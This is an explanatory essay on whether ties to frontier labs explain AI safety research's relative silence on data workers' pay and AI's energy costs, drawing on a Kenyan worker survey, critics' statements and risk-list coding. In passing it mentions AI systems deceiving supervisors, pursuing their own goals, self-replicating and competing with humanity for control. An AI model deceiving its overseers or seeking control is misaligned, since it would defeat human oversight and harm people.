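# Do ties to frontier labs explain AI safety's silence on labor and environmental costs?

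## Production harms, AI safety and AI ethics

*Production harms* are the harms that companies and their suppliers do in making and running artificial intelligence systems, including underpaid or traumatic work preparing training data, heavy energy and water use by data centers, mining, and pollution. The term does not cover harms from what a system does, such as helping a user plan an attack or rejecting qualified job applicants because of their race. Some scholars complain that AI safety researchers neglect production harms, and they blame the field's ties to *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

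### Two examples

*Data workers* label, filter or rate the material that developers use to train AI, often as employees of a contractor. Kenya has become a hub for this work. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025, reaching them through the messaging channel of a local workers' collective. Monthly pay before tax was most often between $200 and $300, and 104 of the 134 earned less than $300, compared with a national average of $540. Short hours explain some of that gap, since 28 respondents worked under 30 hours a week, but 70 worked 40 hours or more.

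Eighty-nine respondents had to look at graphic content, such as violence, self-harm or sexual abuse, and 60 of them saw it every day. Wilson and colleagues found no consistent link between how often people saw such material and what they earned, even after accounting for hours and experience. The respondents were volunteers, and people who join a collective may have more grievances than those who don't, so the figures are a better guide to this group than to Kenyan data work as a whole.

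The answers about employers need more care because the survey was anonymous and relied on the workers' own accounts. Seventy-nine people said they had at some time worked directly for a large technology company, and 51 named OpenAI. The question excluded work through intermediaries, but someone who labels text for an outsourcing firm may well think of the client as the employer. OpenAI had this kind of arrangement with the outsourcing firm Sama.

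For the environmental side, the same team estimated how much electricity it takes to store training data. They collected records of about 554,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share models and data. For each one they multiplied its size by its age and by an assumed 60 kilowatt-hours per terabyte per year. The platform's own storage came to about 1 gigawatt-hour in all, which corresponds to the yearly carbon footprint of roughly 80 people. Copies on users' machines came to more than 2 terawatt-hours, or the footprint of about 217,000 people. That second figure comes from

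E = ε × f × T × D × S

where ε is the same energy intensity, f the share of downloads that users keep (assumed to be 10 percent), T the time they keep them (assumed to be three months), D the number of downloads and S the size of the dataset.

Wilson and colleagues had no measurements of f or T, and the total is proportional to each. Their claim that the estimate is a lower bound is doubtful, because the formula treats every recorded download as a copy of the whole dataset. A total of 2 terawatt-hours would imply well over a billion terabytes of downloads, from a platform whose datasets grew by about a thousand terabytes in the busiest months. The figure for the platform's own storage is more reliable, but it is small compared with the energy used in training. Meta reported using 21.5 gigawatt-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. None of these numbers covers cooling water, minerals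 for hardware or electronic waste, on which companies publish little.

### The two fields

*AI safety* is research and advocacy aimed mainly at preventing severe harm from the behavior or misuse of advanced AI. Its practitioners ask, for instance, how to stop a model from deceiving the people who supervise it or from helping someone make a biological weapon. *AI ethics* is research on the social harms of AI systems and the companies behind them, including bias, labor, surveillance and concentrated power. Newcomers can mistake the two terms for near-synonyms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, did so until 2022. That year Aaronson went on leave from the University of Texas to do safety research at OpenAI, and he concluded that the two communities "despise each other."

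Safety researchers work at frontier labs, universities, government institutes and many small nonprofits. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists 70 technical organizations with about 600 full-time equivalents, and 49 policy, governance and advocacy organizations with about 500. The numbers are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, plus a final intuitive guess, and readers disputed some of them. For example, the post put Google DeepMind's safety team at 30 people, but one commenter thought it had more than 40. Any estimate of the labs' share of the field depends on such judgments, especially whether to count lab staff who do safety work some of the time.

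Plenty of prominent safety work happens outside the labs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare. Its writing team includes people from universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and none of them lists a frontier lab as an affiliation, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers.

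Ethics researchers have their own conferences, the main one being the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Five of the six researchers who presented the Kenyan survey there in 2026 work at European universities, and the sixth works at Techworker Community Africa in Nairobi. Safety and ethics researchers also publish at the same conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers, published at ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, narrowly overtaking ethics papers, which reached 1,213. The general machine learning and language-processing conferences published 97 percent of the safety papers and about two-thirds of the ethics papers. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models and human oversight, but the two groups seldom write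 papers together.

### Whose subject are production harms?

Häggström distinguishes AI safety from AI ethics by the kind of risk each addresses. He says safety concerns existential risk, including the possibility that an AI competes with humanity for control and exterminates us. Ethics concerns the problems of present technology, among which he lists "the energy consumption and carbon footprint" of training and using AI, along with bias, deepfakes, intellectual property and privacy. He calls this a difference of emphasis, grants that there are grey areas, and says his own work is mostly in safety. He does not mention data work among his examples for either field.

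Silva made the same distinction when sorting the conference papers. The ethics categories include one for labor and data work and one for environmental and societal impact, while none of the 19 safety categories covers either. Silva deliberately took this narrow definition of safety from the policies that frontier labs publish, because those policies determine which risks oblige a company to act. A paper about data workers will therefore hardly ever count as safety, so the lack of such papers in the safety categories follows almost entirely from the definition.

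Of 4,226 ethics papers, 58 fell mainly under labor and data work and 33 under environmental and societal impact, about 2 percent in all. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because each paper got a single main category and researchers also publish on data work in journals and conferences outside the ten. Still, most AI ethics research is not about production harms, and any measure of AI safety's silence on them needs that baseline.

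The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* addressed environmental impacts. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped them, along with bias, privacy and copyright, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They pointed to a United Nations panel as one place to address the wider concerns. They kept a section on labor markets, but it covers how AI affects the jobs of people outside AI production. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats environmental and labor harms from production differently. Its category for environmental harm includes the development of AI systems, but its category for worsening jobs covers harm from the widespread use of AI, which leaves data workers without a clear place.

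Some definitions of AI safety are broader. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) counts the socioeconomic and environmental harms of frontier AI as safety matters alongside existential ones. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, broadly defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment "resulting from a system's outcomes," then raises the old question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. A car can pollute while working exactly as designed, and the pollution doesn't lower its crash rating. Leaving pollution out of "car safety" is a decision about which office should deal with it, and doesn't settle how much it matters.

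In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) test the broadest definition of the field, the Safety Conception, against two narrower ones. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms "from AI systems' development and deployment." The Catastrophic Conception confines the field to catastrophic harms, chiefly from future systems. The Engineering Conception admits only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. They think many safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, yet the field often operates on a narrower one. They list environmental harms among the topics that the Catastrophic Conception marginalizes.

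Read literally, the Safety Conception covers production harms. "Development" includes the making of a system, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a safety evaluation might look for environmental harms during training and for harms to workers in the data-processing pipeline. But they also describe the field more loosely, as dealing with harms that AI systems cause, and on that wording it is less clear that production harms count. When labeling training data traumatizes workers, the harm comes from their employer, since the model does not exist yet. Some of the critics' concerns fall outside the conception on any reading, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave questions of power, and of justice for people whom AI has harmed, to other fields. Research on how to spare moderators the worst images would count as safety research, but research on whether they deserve a share of the profits probably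 would not.

Their case for the inclusive account has two parts, and neither fully carries over to production harms. The first is that the account explains why the field's projects belong together. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text it learned from, so a boundary between the two is arbitrary. This argument works well for bias and toxicity but less well for wages and electricity, since research that explains a model's inner workings will not raise anyone's pay or cool a data center. Safety and production harms do connect at one point, because safety methods themselves require data work. Developers filter hateful text out of training material and train models on people's ratings of the answers. Among the Kenyan respondents, 67 moderated content and 33 checked user preferences of the kind that chatbots learn from.

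The other part is practical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent with one that considers only catastrophes, and conclude that the first will prevent more harm. That result is nearly guaranteed, because they stipulate that the inclusive community ranks its projects well. Actual fields do not, and a narrow field with shared methods could conceivably achieve more than a wide one without them. Including a harm in the field also wouldn't ensure that researchers work on it. A researcher could accept the Safety Conception, agree that data workers suffer harms the field should care about, and still put catastrophes first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own rule requires this if work on catastrophes prevents more harm, though they suspect that it does not.

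### Lab ties

A definition could thus explain much of the silence without any influence from employers. But researchers and institutions choose their definitions, and the critics suspect that the labs have influenced the choice. That influence would come through *lab ties*, which take three forms. A researcher may hold a job at a frontier lab, as Aaronson did during his leave. A researcher elsewhere may rely on money from a lab or its investors. And a researcher may share the beliefs of the labs' leaders without taking anything from them, such as the belief that AI could cause human extinction. Häggström notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic acknowledged this risk in a public statement in 2023.

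Two questions remain. The first is whether AI safety researchers say less about production harms than one should expect of a field with their aims, given how little even AI ethics publishes on the subject. If they do, the second is whether their ties to frontier labs are the reason, or whether they would have chosen the same topics without them.

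## The critics' argument and what it predicts

Critics seldom state the full claim, which is that ties to labs make safety researchers neglect the harm AI production does to workers and the environment. Some write about the billionaires behind AI safety and others about data workers or data centers, often leaving readers to connect the two. Anyone who wants to test the claim must first piece it together from several people's statements.

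### The 2022 essay

The best-known criticism of the field's backers is *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022), a Wired essay by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had left Google after a dispute over a paper. The essay criticizes *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and that supplies AI safety with much of its money and many of its recruits. Many effective altruists think the world's most pressing problem is to stop a superhuman machine from exterminating humanity. Gebru argued that rich donors with this belief had pushed AI research toward building a "beneficial" general intelligence, and so helped start a race for ever larger models.

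She concluded that "research priorities follow the funding," and her evidence is mostly about money. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel were among the founders who committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it, she wrote, from three donors linked to effective altruism: Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency company FTX had just gone bankrupt. Bankman-Fried's charitable fund was advertised as the sponsor of a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Effective altruists also paid for recruiting on college campuses.

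The harms she mentioned come mainly from AI products and fall on marginalized groups. They include hateful text, disinformation, stereotypes and sexual images of children. She did not mention data workers' pay or data centers' electricity, and came closest to a harm from producing AI when she criticized companies for taking artists' work without consent. In her account, the safety field's money comes from donors who also back the labs, rather than from the labs themselves. Her criticism therefore covers a university researcher who has never taken a lab's money but holds a grant from one of its investors.

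These payments gave the donors an opportunity to influence research, but the recipients might have studied the same topics without the money, since a donor who fears extinction will naturally look for researchers who already fear it.

Someone copied the essay onto the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and asked whether to build a database of "misinformation targeting EA." One commenter opposed the idea, arguing that rebutting "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces" would waste effective altruists' time. Another took Gebru's concerns seriously but rejected her view that financial interests had captured the movement. This commenter suggested that the best way to prove her wrong would be to work on problems such as the carbon footprint of AI training and the exploitation of labor to produce datasets.

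The commenter, not the essay, brought up both production harms. A thread of three comments is poor evidence of what the movement thinks, but the suggestion is a useful test of Gebru's account. Sustained work on data labor by people with effective altruist funding would count heavily against the account. The absence of such work would be weaker evidence for it, because people can rank other problems higher without having been captured.

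### The 2023 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it. Gebru and her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, responded with a statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she had founded. The statement, DAIR (2023), blamed *longtermism*, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, for ignoring harms that AI already causes. It listed three groups of harms that the letter left out: "worker exploitation and massive data theft," the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

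Labor is on that list, and the authors also mentioned workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of AI systems. The statement does not mention the environment, although its authors had thought about it. Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the 2021 paper's authors, put environmental costs first among the risks of large models in slides summarizing the paper (Bender, 2022). A short public text leaves out much that its authors care about, which is a reason for caution when critics infer neglect from the open letter's omissions.

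The authors also described academics in general as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" when arguing about who should decide AI's future. They did not claim that money had kept exploited workers out of the letter.

### Statements from 2024 to 2026

Karen Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* is a history of OpenAI, has been the most direct about who employs AI researchers. She told The Intercept (2026) that most of them either work for AI companies or take money from them in some form, and that the companies censor inconvenient findings. She also described data workers in Kenya who earn a couple of dollars a day, and gas turbines that pollute the air around Musk's data center in Memphis. But her remark was about AI researchers in general, and she did not accuse safety researchers of keeping quiet about the workers in Kenya. The harm she described was the loss of a true scientific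 picture of what the technology can and can't do.

In *Behind the scenes of the Empire of AI*, an interview with the Turkish news site bianet, Karen Hao explained how AI companies control research. Their legal and communications departments review it before publication, and long before that, the companies choose which researchers get the resources to pursue a question. She added that people who fear an AI catastrophe seldom acknowledge harms happening now. She had expected their fear to be marketing but learned that for some it was sincere, though executives find it convenient for warding off regulation.

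In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao gives the example of Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate. In her paraphrase, senators asked OpenAI's chief executive about jobs, environmental impact and copyright, and he told them to worry about rogue AI systems instead. If that is right, a lab leader used a safety argument to change the subject, but this doesn't show that safety researchers made the argument for that purpose.

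Other critics describe corporate influence on AI research as a whole. *Artificial Power*, a June 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that corporate labs' dominance at the main conferences has cemented industry's influence over the direction of research, partly because companies own the resources that large models need. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the scholars Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what people can say in computer science publications. If these critics are right, safety researchers are a special case of a wider problem, and comparing them with other computer scientists would understate the effect of ties to frontier labs.

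Another group of critics focuses on beliefs. According to TIME, Gebru's institute studies both poorly paid data workers and the ideologies of people trying to build general intelligence. She and her colleague Émile Torres argue that these ideologies make their followers tolerate inequality and poverty if that makes a good outcome for humanity slightly more likely. The two subjects are connected because a person with such beliefs could know all about the workers and still think their poor pay acceptable.

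Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, describes a milder form of the same attitude. In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (2024), she recalls that after she gave a talk on racist technology in 2016, a mathematician assured her that AI would eventually show people how to solve such problems. In a talk that The Nerd Reich's *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’* recommends, she said that billionaires who build bunkers against an AI apocalypse "are not reliable stewards of the collective good." These remarks are about discrimination and billionaires, not data work or safety researchers.

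Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna do discuss the environment in their book *The AI Con*. *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025) quotes them as saying they would expect people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" to be fighting for the political will to decarbonize. Instead, they see a rush toward larger models that consume more energy. As net.wars' *The AI Con* (2025) explains, they treat "doomers," who warn of catastrophe, and "boosters," who promise abundance, as two sides of one coin, and accuse both of ignoring present harms. It is fair to blame people for this rush if they build large models while warning about extinction, but the criticism is weaker against the many who share that fear and want the building to stop.

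Two other works criticize the field's boundaries. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) faults the traditional focus on harmful outputs and existential risk, but it is about people whose jobs AI disrupts. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that terms like "catastrophic risk" support ideas of safety that mainly serve particular commercial and political interests. As found earlier, a narrow definition of safety accounts for much of the silence. If commercial interests helped to narrow that definition, then it is one of the ways lab ties produce the silence rather than an alternative explanation.

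### The nearest thing to the whole claim

The fullest version of this argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the social effects of automated systems. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that longtermism and effective altruism attract "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley, and that they divert attention from environmental damage, among other things. They reason that companies' profits are safe if advanced AI stays under control, and no longer matter if it escapes control and wipes out humanity, so a company can fund research on extinction and appear responsible without putting its business at risk.

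The critics' argument leaves out the cost of prevention. Tests, delays and limits on training cost a company money today, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. The 2023 open letter asked for a halt, which is about the most expensive safety measure possible for a frontier lab.

Loi and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. They cite grants, including the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety. They also looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in late August 2025, which seemed to show substantial hiring for speculative scenarios and fewer research openings on societal impact. Their example of a societal impact opening was an OpenAI post for a manager of environmental and supply chain responsibility, which suggests that the company was hiring for the subject, though probably outside its safety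 research. Finally, they examined *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, which covers AI-enabled autocracies, new weapons and a race for resources in space but doesn't mention the environmental harm from AI's energy use. This omission is better evidence than an omission from an open letter, because the essay's long list of "grand challenges" is meant to be comprehensive.

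The critics also noticed a belief that would make the environmental harm look temporary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate would "far outweigh the energy costs."

Even this paper covers only half of the critics' claim. It includes data workers' conditions among AlgorithmWatch's own subjects but doesn't claim that safety researchers ignore them. The labor half comes from DAIR, and the account of employment comes from Hao.

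| Critic and date | Tie named | Harm said to be neglected | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, November 2022 | Money from billionaires linked to effective altruism | Harm from AI products to marginalized groups | Funding of labs, campus groups and a workshop |
| DAIR, March 2023 | Longtermist beliefs; academics' dependence on Silicon Valley money | Worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media, concentrated power | Omissions from the open letter |
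| Burrell and Metcalf, in Hendrix, May 2024 | Industrialists' power, wealth and ideology | The AI industry's power over discussion of itself | An argument about computer science publications |
| Benjamin, October 2024, and an undated talk | Billionaires' wealth; faith that AI will solve social problems | Discrimination; the collective good | A mathematician's remark; billionaires' private projects |
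| Bender and Hanna, in Walters, 2025 | Shared belief in AI's extraordinary power | Climate damage and other present harms | The growth of models and their energy use |
| AI Now Institute, June 2025 | Company resources and presence at conferences | No single harm; the direction of AI research | Corporate labs' dominance at conferences |
| Hao, in Democracy Now!, June 2025 | A lab chief's use of safety arguments | Jobs, environmental impact, copyright | Altman's Senate testimony, in paraphrase |
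| Loi and colleagues, September 2025 | Grants, hiring and shared outlook | Environmental damage and other present harms | Grant totals, job advertisements, an essay's omissions |
| Hao, in The Intercept, January 2026 | Employment and company funding | Inconvenient findings about AI | Her reporting on the industry |

### The argument as premises

Put together, the critics' case looks like this:

1. Safety researchers give less attention to production harms than one would expect from their aims.
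2. Many of them have lab ties of one kind or another.
3. Attention to production harms would cost the labs money, through higher wages, slower construction of data centers or a worse reputation.
4. These ties discourage researchers from raising subjects that would cost the labs money.
5. Without the ties, the same field would give production harms substantially more attention.

Therefore, lab ties explain much of the silence.

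Critics have put most of their effort into showing that the ties exist, which few people deny. They have said least about the last premise, that the ties change what researchers publish. A lab might well discourage its staff from writing about data centers, but people who came to study deceptive models may never have wanted to write about data centers, in which case the pressure makes no difference.

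The ties could work in several ways. A *selection effect* comes from who enters or stays in a group, rather than from the group changing its members. Hao's remark that companies choose who gets research resources describes one. An *agenda effect* is an employer's or funder's influence on which questions people study, as distinct from which answers they report. Gebru's sentence about priorities and funding describes one. A legal department's review can also stop or alter a finished paper. Each would leave a lab with few critics of its labor practices, but only the agenda effect and legal review require researchers to behave differently than they otherwise would.

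Beliefs can produce silence even when no one's money is at stake, so they need a separate version of the argument. Loi and colleagues worry about calculations like this one. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected benefit is a million lives, which will outweigh better pay for data workers. Someone who accepts the calculation will neglect production harms whether or not they have ties to a frontier lab.

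That weakens the case against the labs, unless their money helped to spread the belief. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), Alice Crary, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, traces the movement to discussions of general AI that were under way by 2007, and holds that its ability to raise money came from its AI ties. Those discussions are older than OpenAI, so lab money cannot have created the original concern about extinction, though it could have made it far more common among people who study AI.

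### Four predictions

If the argument is correct, AI safety researchers should in fact write little about labor and environmental costs, and less than researchers in comparable fields write about such costs in their own areas. AI ethics is an awkward comparison because labor and the environment are among its recognized subjects. Researchers who study other dangers of using a product, such as car crashes or software vulnerabilities, would be a better comparison. If crash researchers also say little about mining for car batteries, the silence on data work looks like ordinary specialization. Crash researchers may have industry ties too, so the comparison needs people whose ties are weak.

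Small samples will mislead here. If safety papers dealt with production harms as rarely as Silva's ethics papers did, a group of 100 would contain none about 11 percent of the time, and that chance would fall below 5 percent only at roughly 140 papers. Anyone counting must also decide how to treat disagreement with the critics. Andy Masley, who directs Effective Altruism DC, challenged the water figures in Hao's *Empire of AI*, and she told The Intercept that she had corrected a comparison that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Masley is part of the community around AI safety and was discussing an environmental cost in public, so his challenge was not silence. But he was arguing that critics had overstated the cost, which is hardly what they were asking for.

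The critics' argument also predicts deeper silence where ties are stronger. Lab employees should give production harms the least attention, researchers on grants from labs or their investors somewhat more, and researchers with neither tie the most. Shared beliefs don't follow that ranking. A longtermist at an independent institute should be about as quiet as one at Anthropic if beliefs explain the silence, and noticeably less quiet if employment does. The useful comparisons are therefore between people who have one kind of tie but not another.

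Such differences will be hard to measure by counting papers. At the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance and 80 percent power), distinguishing a rate of 2 percent from a rate of 1 percent takes about 2,300 papers in each group, far more safety papers than Silva counted for all of 2025. Policy documents, public statements and answers to direct questions may reveal more, because people are freer to choose their subjects there than when they report an experiment.

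A gradient of this kind could still come from selection, since a person who cares most about data workers may never apply to a frontier lab. Following the same people over time helps with that problem. The critics' most useful prediction is that researchers' attention to production harms should change when their ties do. Those who join a lab should turn away from the subject, and those who leave should return to it or take it up. Funding can also change suddenly. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to its grantees' research, so the bankruptcy could serve as a natural experiment, but only for grantees who moved on to funders with different priorities.

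Some former employees have confidentiality agreements or still own shares, so resigning doesn't end every tie and their silence is hard to interpret. But if a former employee who is free to speak criticizes the lab over extinction risk and never mentions data work, the belief explanation accounts for that silence more easily than the employment explanation does.

Finally, if the critics are right, researchers with ties to the labs should also avoid other subjects that would cost the labs money. Production harms would then be one gap among several, and the critics' lists suggest that the others would include copyright, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Whether existential risk is such a subject is disputed. Loi and colleagues think that discussing it costs the companies nothing, but the demand for a pause suggests that it could cost them a great deal. Hao would reply that warnings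 about future systems postpone regulation, pointing to Altman, who welcomed rules while steering them toward models that did not yet exist.

A clean test therefore needs topics that involve costs to the labs now. Production harms differ in how much they would cost the labs to address. Altman has talked of building 250 gigawatts of data centers at a cost of $10 trillion, and limiting that plan would cost far more than doubling the pay of the Kenyan workers in Wilson and colleagues' survey. If money keeps researchers with lab ties quiet, they should be more reluctant to discuss electricity than wages. Equal silence on both would point toward specialization, beliefs, or a fear of scandal, since underpaid workers can cause a scandal as easily as a power plant can.

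## How much AI safety work says about labor and environmental costs

The critics' first prediction is that AI safety researchers write little about labor and environmental costs. Researchers have measured some of the coverage of these costs in lists of AI risks, government documents, company policies and academic papers, though usually for some other purpose.

### Lists of AI risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the largest collection of such lists, a public database called the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 1,725 risks from 74 documents that each propose a general classification of the ways AI could cause harm. The documents come from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits, and all but five appeared after 2020.

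The team copied each risk in its original wording. One of three coders then assigned it to the best-fitting of 24 subdomains, such as "Environmental harm" or "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation," and discussed difficult cases with the others. Separate codes record whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment to end users. A document counts as covering a subdomain if at least one of its risks was assigned to it. The coders could not place 13 percent of the risks, and nobody has yet checked whether outsiders would code the rest the same way.

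Environmental harm appears in 38 percent of the documents, and "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality" in 44 percent. Each accounts for about 4 percent of the risks. Cyberattacks and weapons appear in 60 percent of the documents, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own in 49 percent. Only 26 percent cover AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or self-replication, a central subject of AI safety. People who write general lists of AI risks therefore mention the environment fairly often. Slattery and colleagues also report 77 percent for "socioeconomic and environmental" harm, but that category includes weak regulation and races between developers, so it is a poor measure of production harms.

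The 44 percent figure is also weak evidence about attention to data workers, because this subdomain, like the job category in the survey of 272 experts, concerns the widespread use of AI. The database's public website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives as examples automated jobs, worse employment and workers' exploitative dependence on their employers. These examples fit a cashier who loses her job to software better than a Kenyan who labels violent text to train it.

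Data work does appear in the supplement to the 2026 paper, where Slattery and colleagues write that generative AI companies have exploited refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes for crowdwork, small paid tasks handed out online. They cite three documents, whose first authors are at the privacy group EPIC, the platform Hugging Face and Google DeepMind. Other documents may mention this exploitation too, but three is about 4 percent of the total, far below 44 percent. The timing codes also suggest that data work gets little coverage. Only 11 percent of the risks in this subdomain, about six of more than 1,500 overall, arise before deployment, when much of the labeling takes place. Some data workers rate or moderate the output of finished products, so a few later risks could concern them too.

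Across the whole database, 13 percent of risks arise before deployment, up from 10 percent in the 2024 edition, and 62 percent arise afterwards. The remaining quarter span both periods or have no clear timing. The 13 percent is a bad measure of the attention people pay to how AI is made, because it includes coding errors and biased training data and leaves out most environmental risks. The coders put 15 percent of environmental risks before deployment, 38 percent after it and 46 percent in the mixed or unclear group. The supplement's example of a mixed case is a sentence about generative models' need for electricity, cooling water and rare metals.

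In the codes for causes, the documents most often attribute environmental harm to the AI system (46 percent of the risks, against 29 percent for people), whereas in every other socioeconomic subdomain they most often attribute the harm to people. Authors apparently tend to write that models consume energy, without mentioning the companies that decide how many models to train and where the power comes from.

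### Which lists leave production harms out

These averages combine AI safety documents with all the others, but the supplement gives the codes for each document. At least nine are about catastrophic or societal-scale risk, alignment, or general and advanced AI. They include *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), whose first author is at Google DeepMind, and *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), from Peking University. None of the nine is coded for environmental harm or for inequality and job quality.

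That fits the critics' prediction, but these lists are narrow in general. They cover between three and four subdomains on average, compared with a median of eight for the whole database, and none of the nine has a code for discrimination or for leaks of private information either. A critic can reply that attention to privacy and discrimination could also hurt the labs, so we would expect lab ties to keep those subjects off the lists too. But three of the nine cover competition between AI developers, where the usual complaint is that companies neglect safety in order to win. People trying to spare the labs embarrassment would be unlikely to include that.

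A document can mention a topic without being coded for it. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's classification of societal-scale risks, one of the nine, lists "pollution, resource depletion" among the side effects that profit-seeking developers may tolerate. The supplement quotes this under competition between developers, and because each risk gets only one subdomain, the count can miss a mention of the environment.

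Some documents from the safety community cover production harms. A 2025 framework by Chin covers only five subdomains, and one of them is environmental harm. The other four are weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human autonomy, competition between developers, and AI that pursues its own goals. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter. His 2025 framework covers 18 subdomains, including environmental harm and job quality.

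Researchers at a frontier lab produced the most influential work on these costs. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), whose first author is Laura Weidinger of DeepMind, is the most cited document in the repository, with 1,106 citations. Slattery and colleagues built their subdomains from its 2022 successor, one of whose six areas covers environmental and socioeconomic harms. Weidinger's 2023 paper on evaluating generative AI has "safety" in its title and is one of the three that the supplement cites on crowdwork. So working at a frontier lab did not stop these researchers from raising either subject. Their colleagues did not necessarily do the same, and the lab also produced *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* in 2023.

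| Document | Subdomains covered, of 24 | Environmental harm | Inequality and job quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, 2023 | 2 | No | No |
| *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, 2023 | 3 | No | No |
| Chin, 2025 | 5 | Yes | No |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023 | 6 | No | No |
| Weidinger, 2021 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Weidinger, 2023 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
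| Uuk, 2025 | 18 | Yes | Yes |

The repository is itself a small piece of evidence. Its funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which Loi and colleagues cited as a source of the field's outsized resources. Uuk is one of the repository's ten authors. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the work, and environmental harm has its own subdomain. But they also hope their review will reduce duplication, and they give socioeconomic and environmental harm as an example of a subject that new lists keep repeating. That is a reasonable point about lists, but it would be a mistake to extend it to research. Adding a line to a list takes an author almost no effort, so the lists are better evidence of which harms people recognize than of which ones they work on.

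### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues left environmental impacts out of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the field's best-known survey of evidence. Slattery and colleagues had classified the 2025 edition under 11 subdomains of AI risk, including one for environmental harm and one for inequality and job quality.

Lab employment is an unlikely explanation for this, since the labs' staff appear among the reviewers but not the writers, and only a record of the reviewers' comments could show that they had asked for the cut. Bias, privacy and copyright, all of which can cost a lab money, were cut at the same time. The critics would expect that pattern, but the writers' stated reason would explain it equally well, because none of the four depends on a model being at the frontier of capabilities. An older and much weaker model can also infringe copyright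 or discriminate.

The comparison is less clear for data workers. The 2025 edition could have received its job-quality code for discussing automation alone, and the labor section of the 2026 edition is about people outside AI production. The codes therefore can't show whether the 2026 edition dropped data workers or the 2025 edition hadn't covered them either.

### Government documents and company policies

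Safety researchers may not be unusual in neglecting the environment, because AI laws and policies also cover it less than most other risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents against the 24 subdomains of its risk repository. The documents came from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Environmental harm was among the five subdomains that the fewest documents covered, along with AI welfare, risks from groups of interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, and the concentration of power. Security, weak governance, robustness, privacy and transparency received the most coverage.

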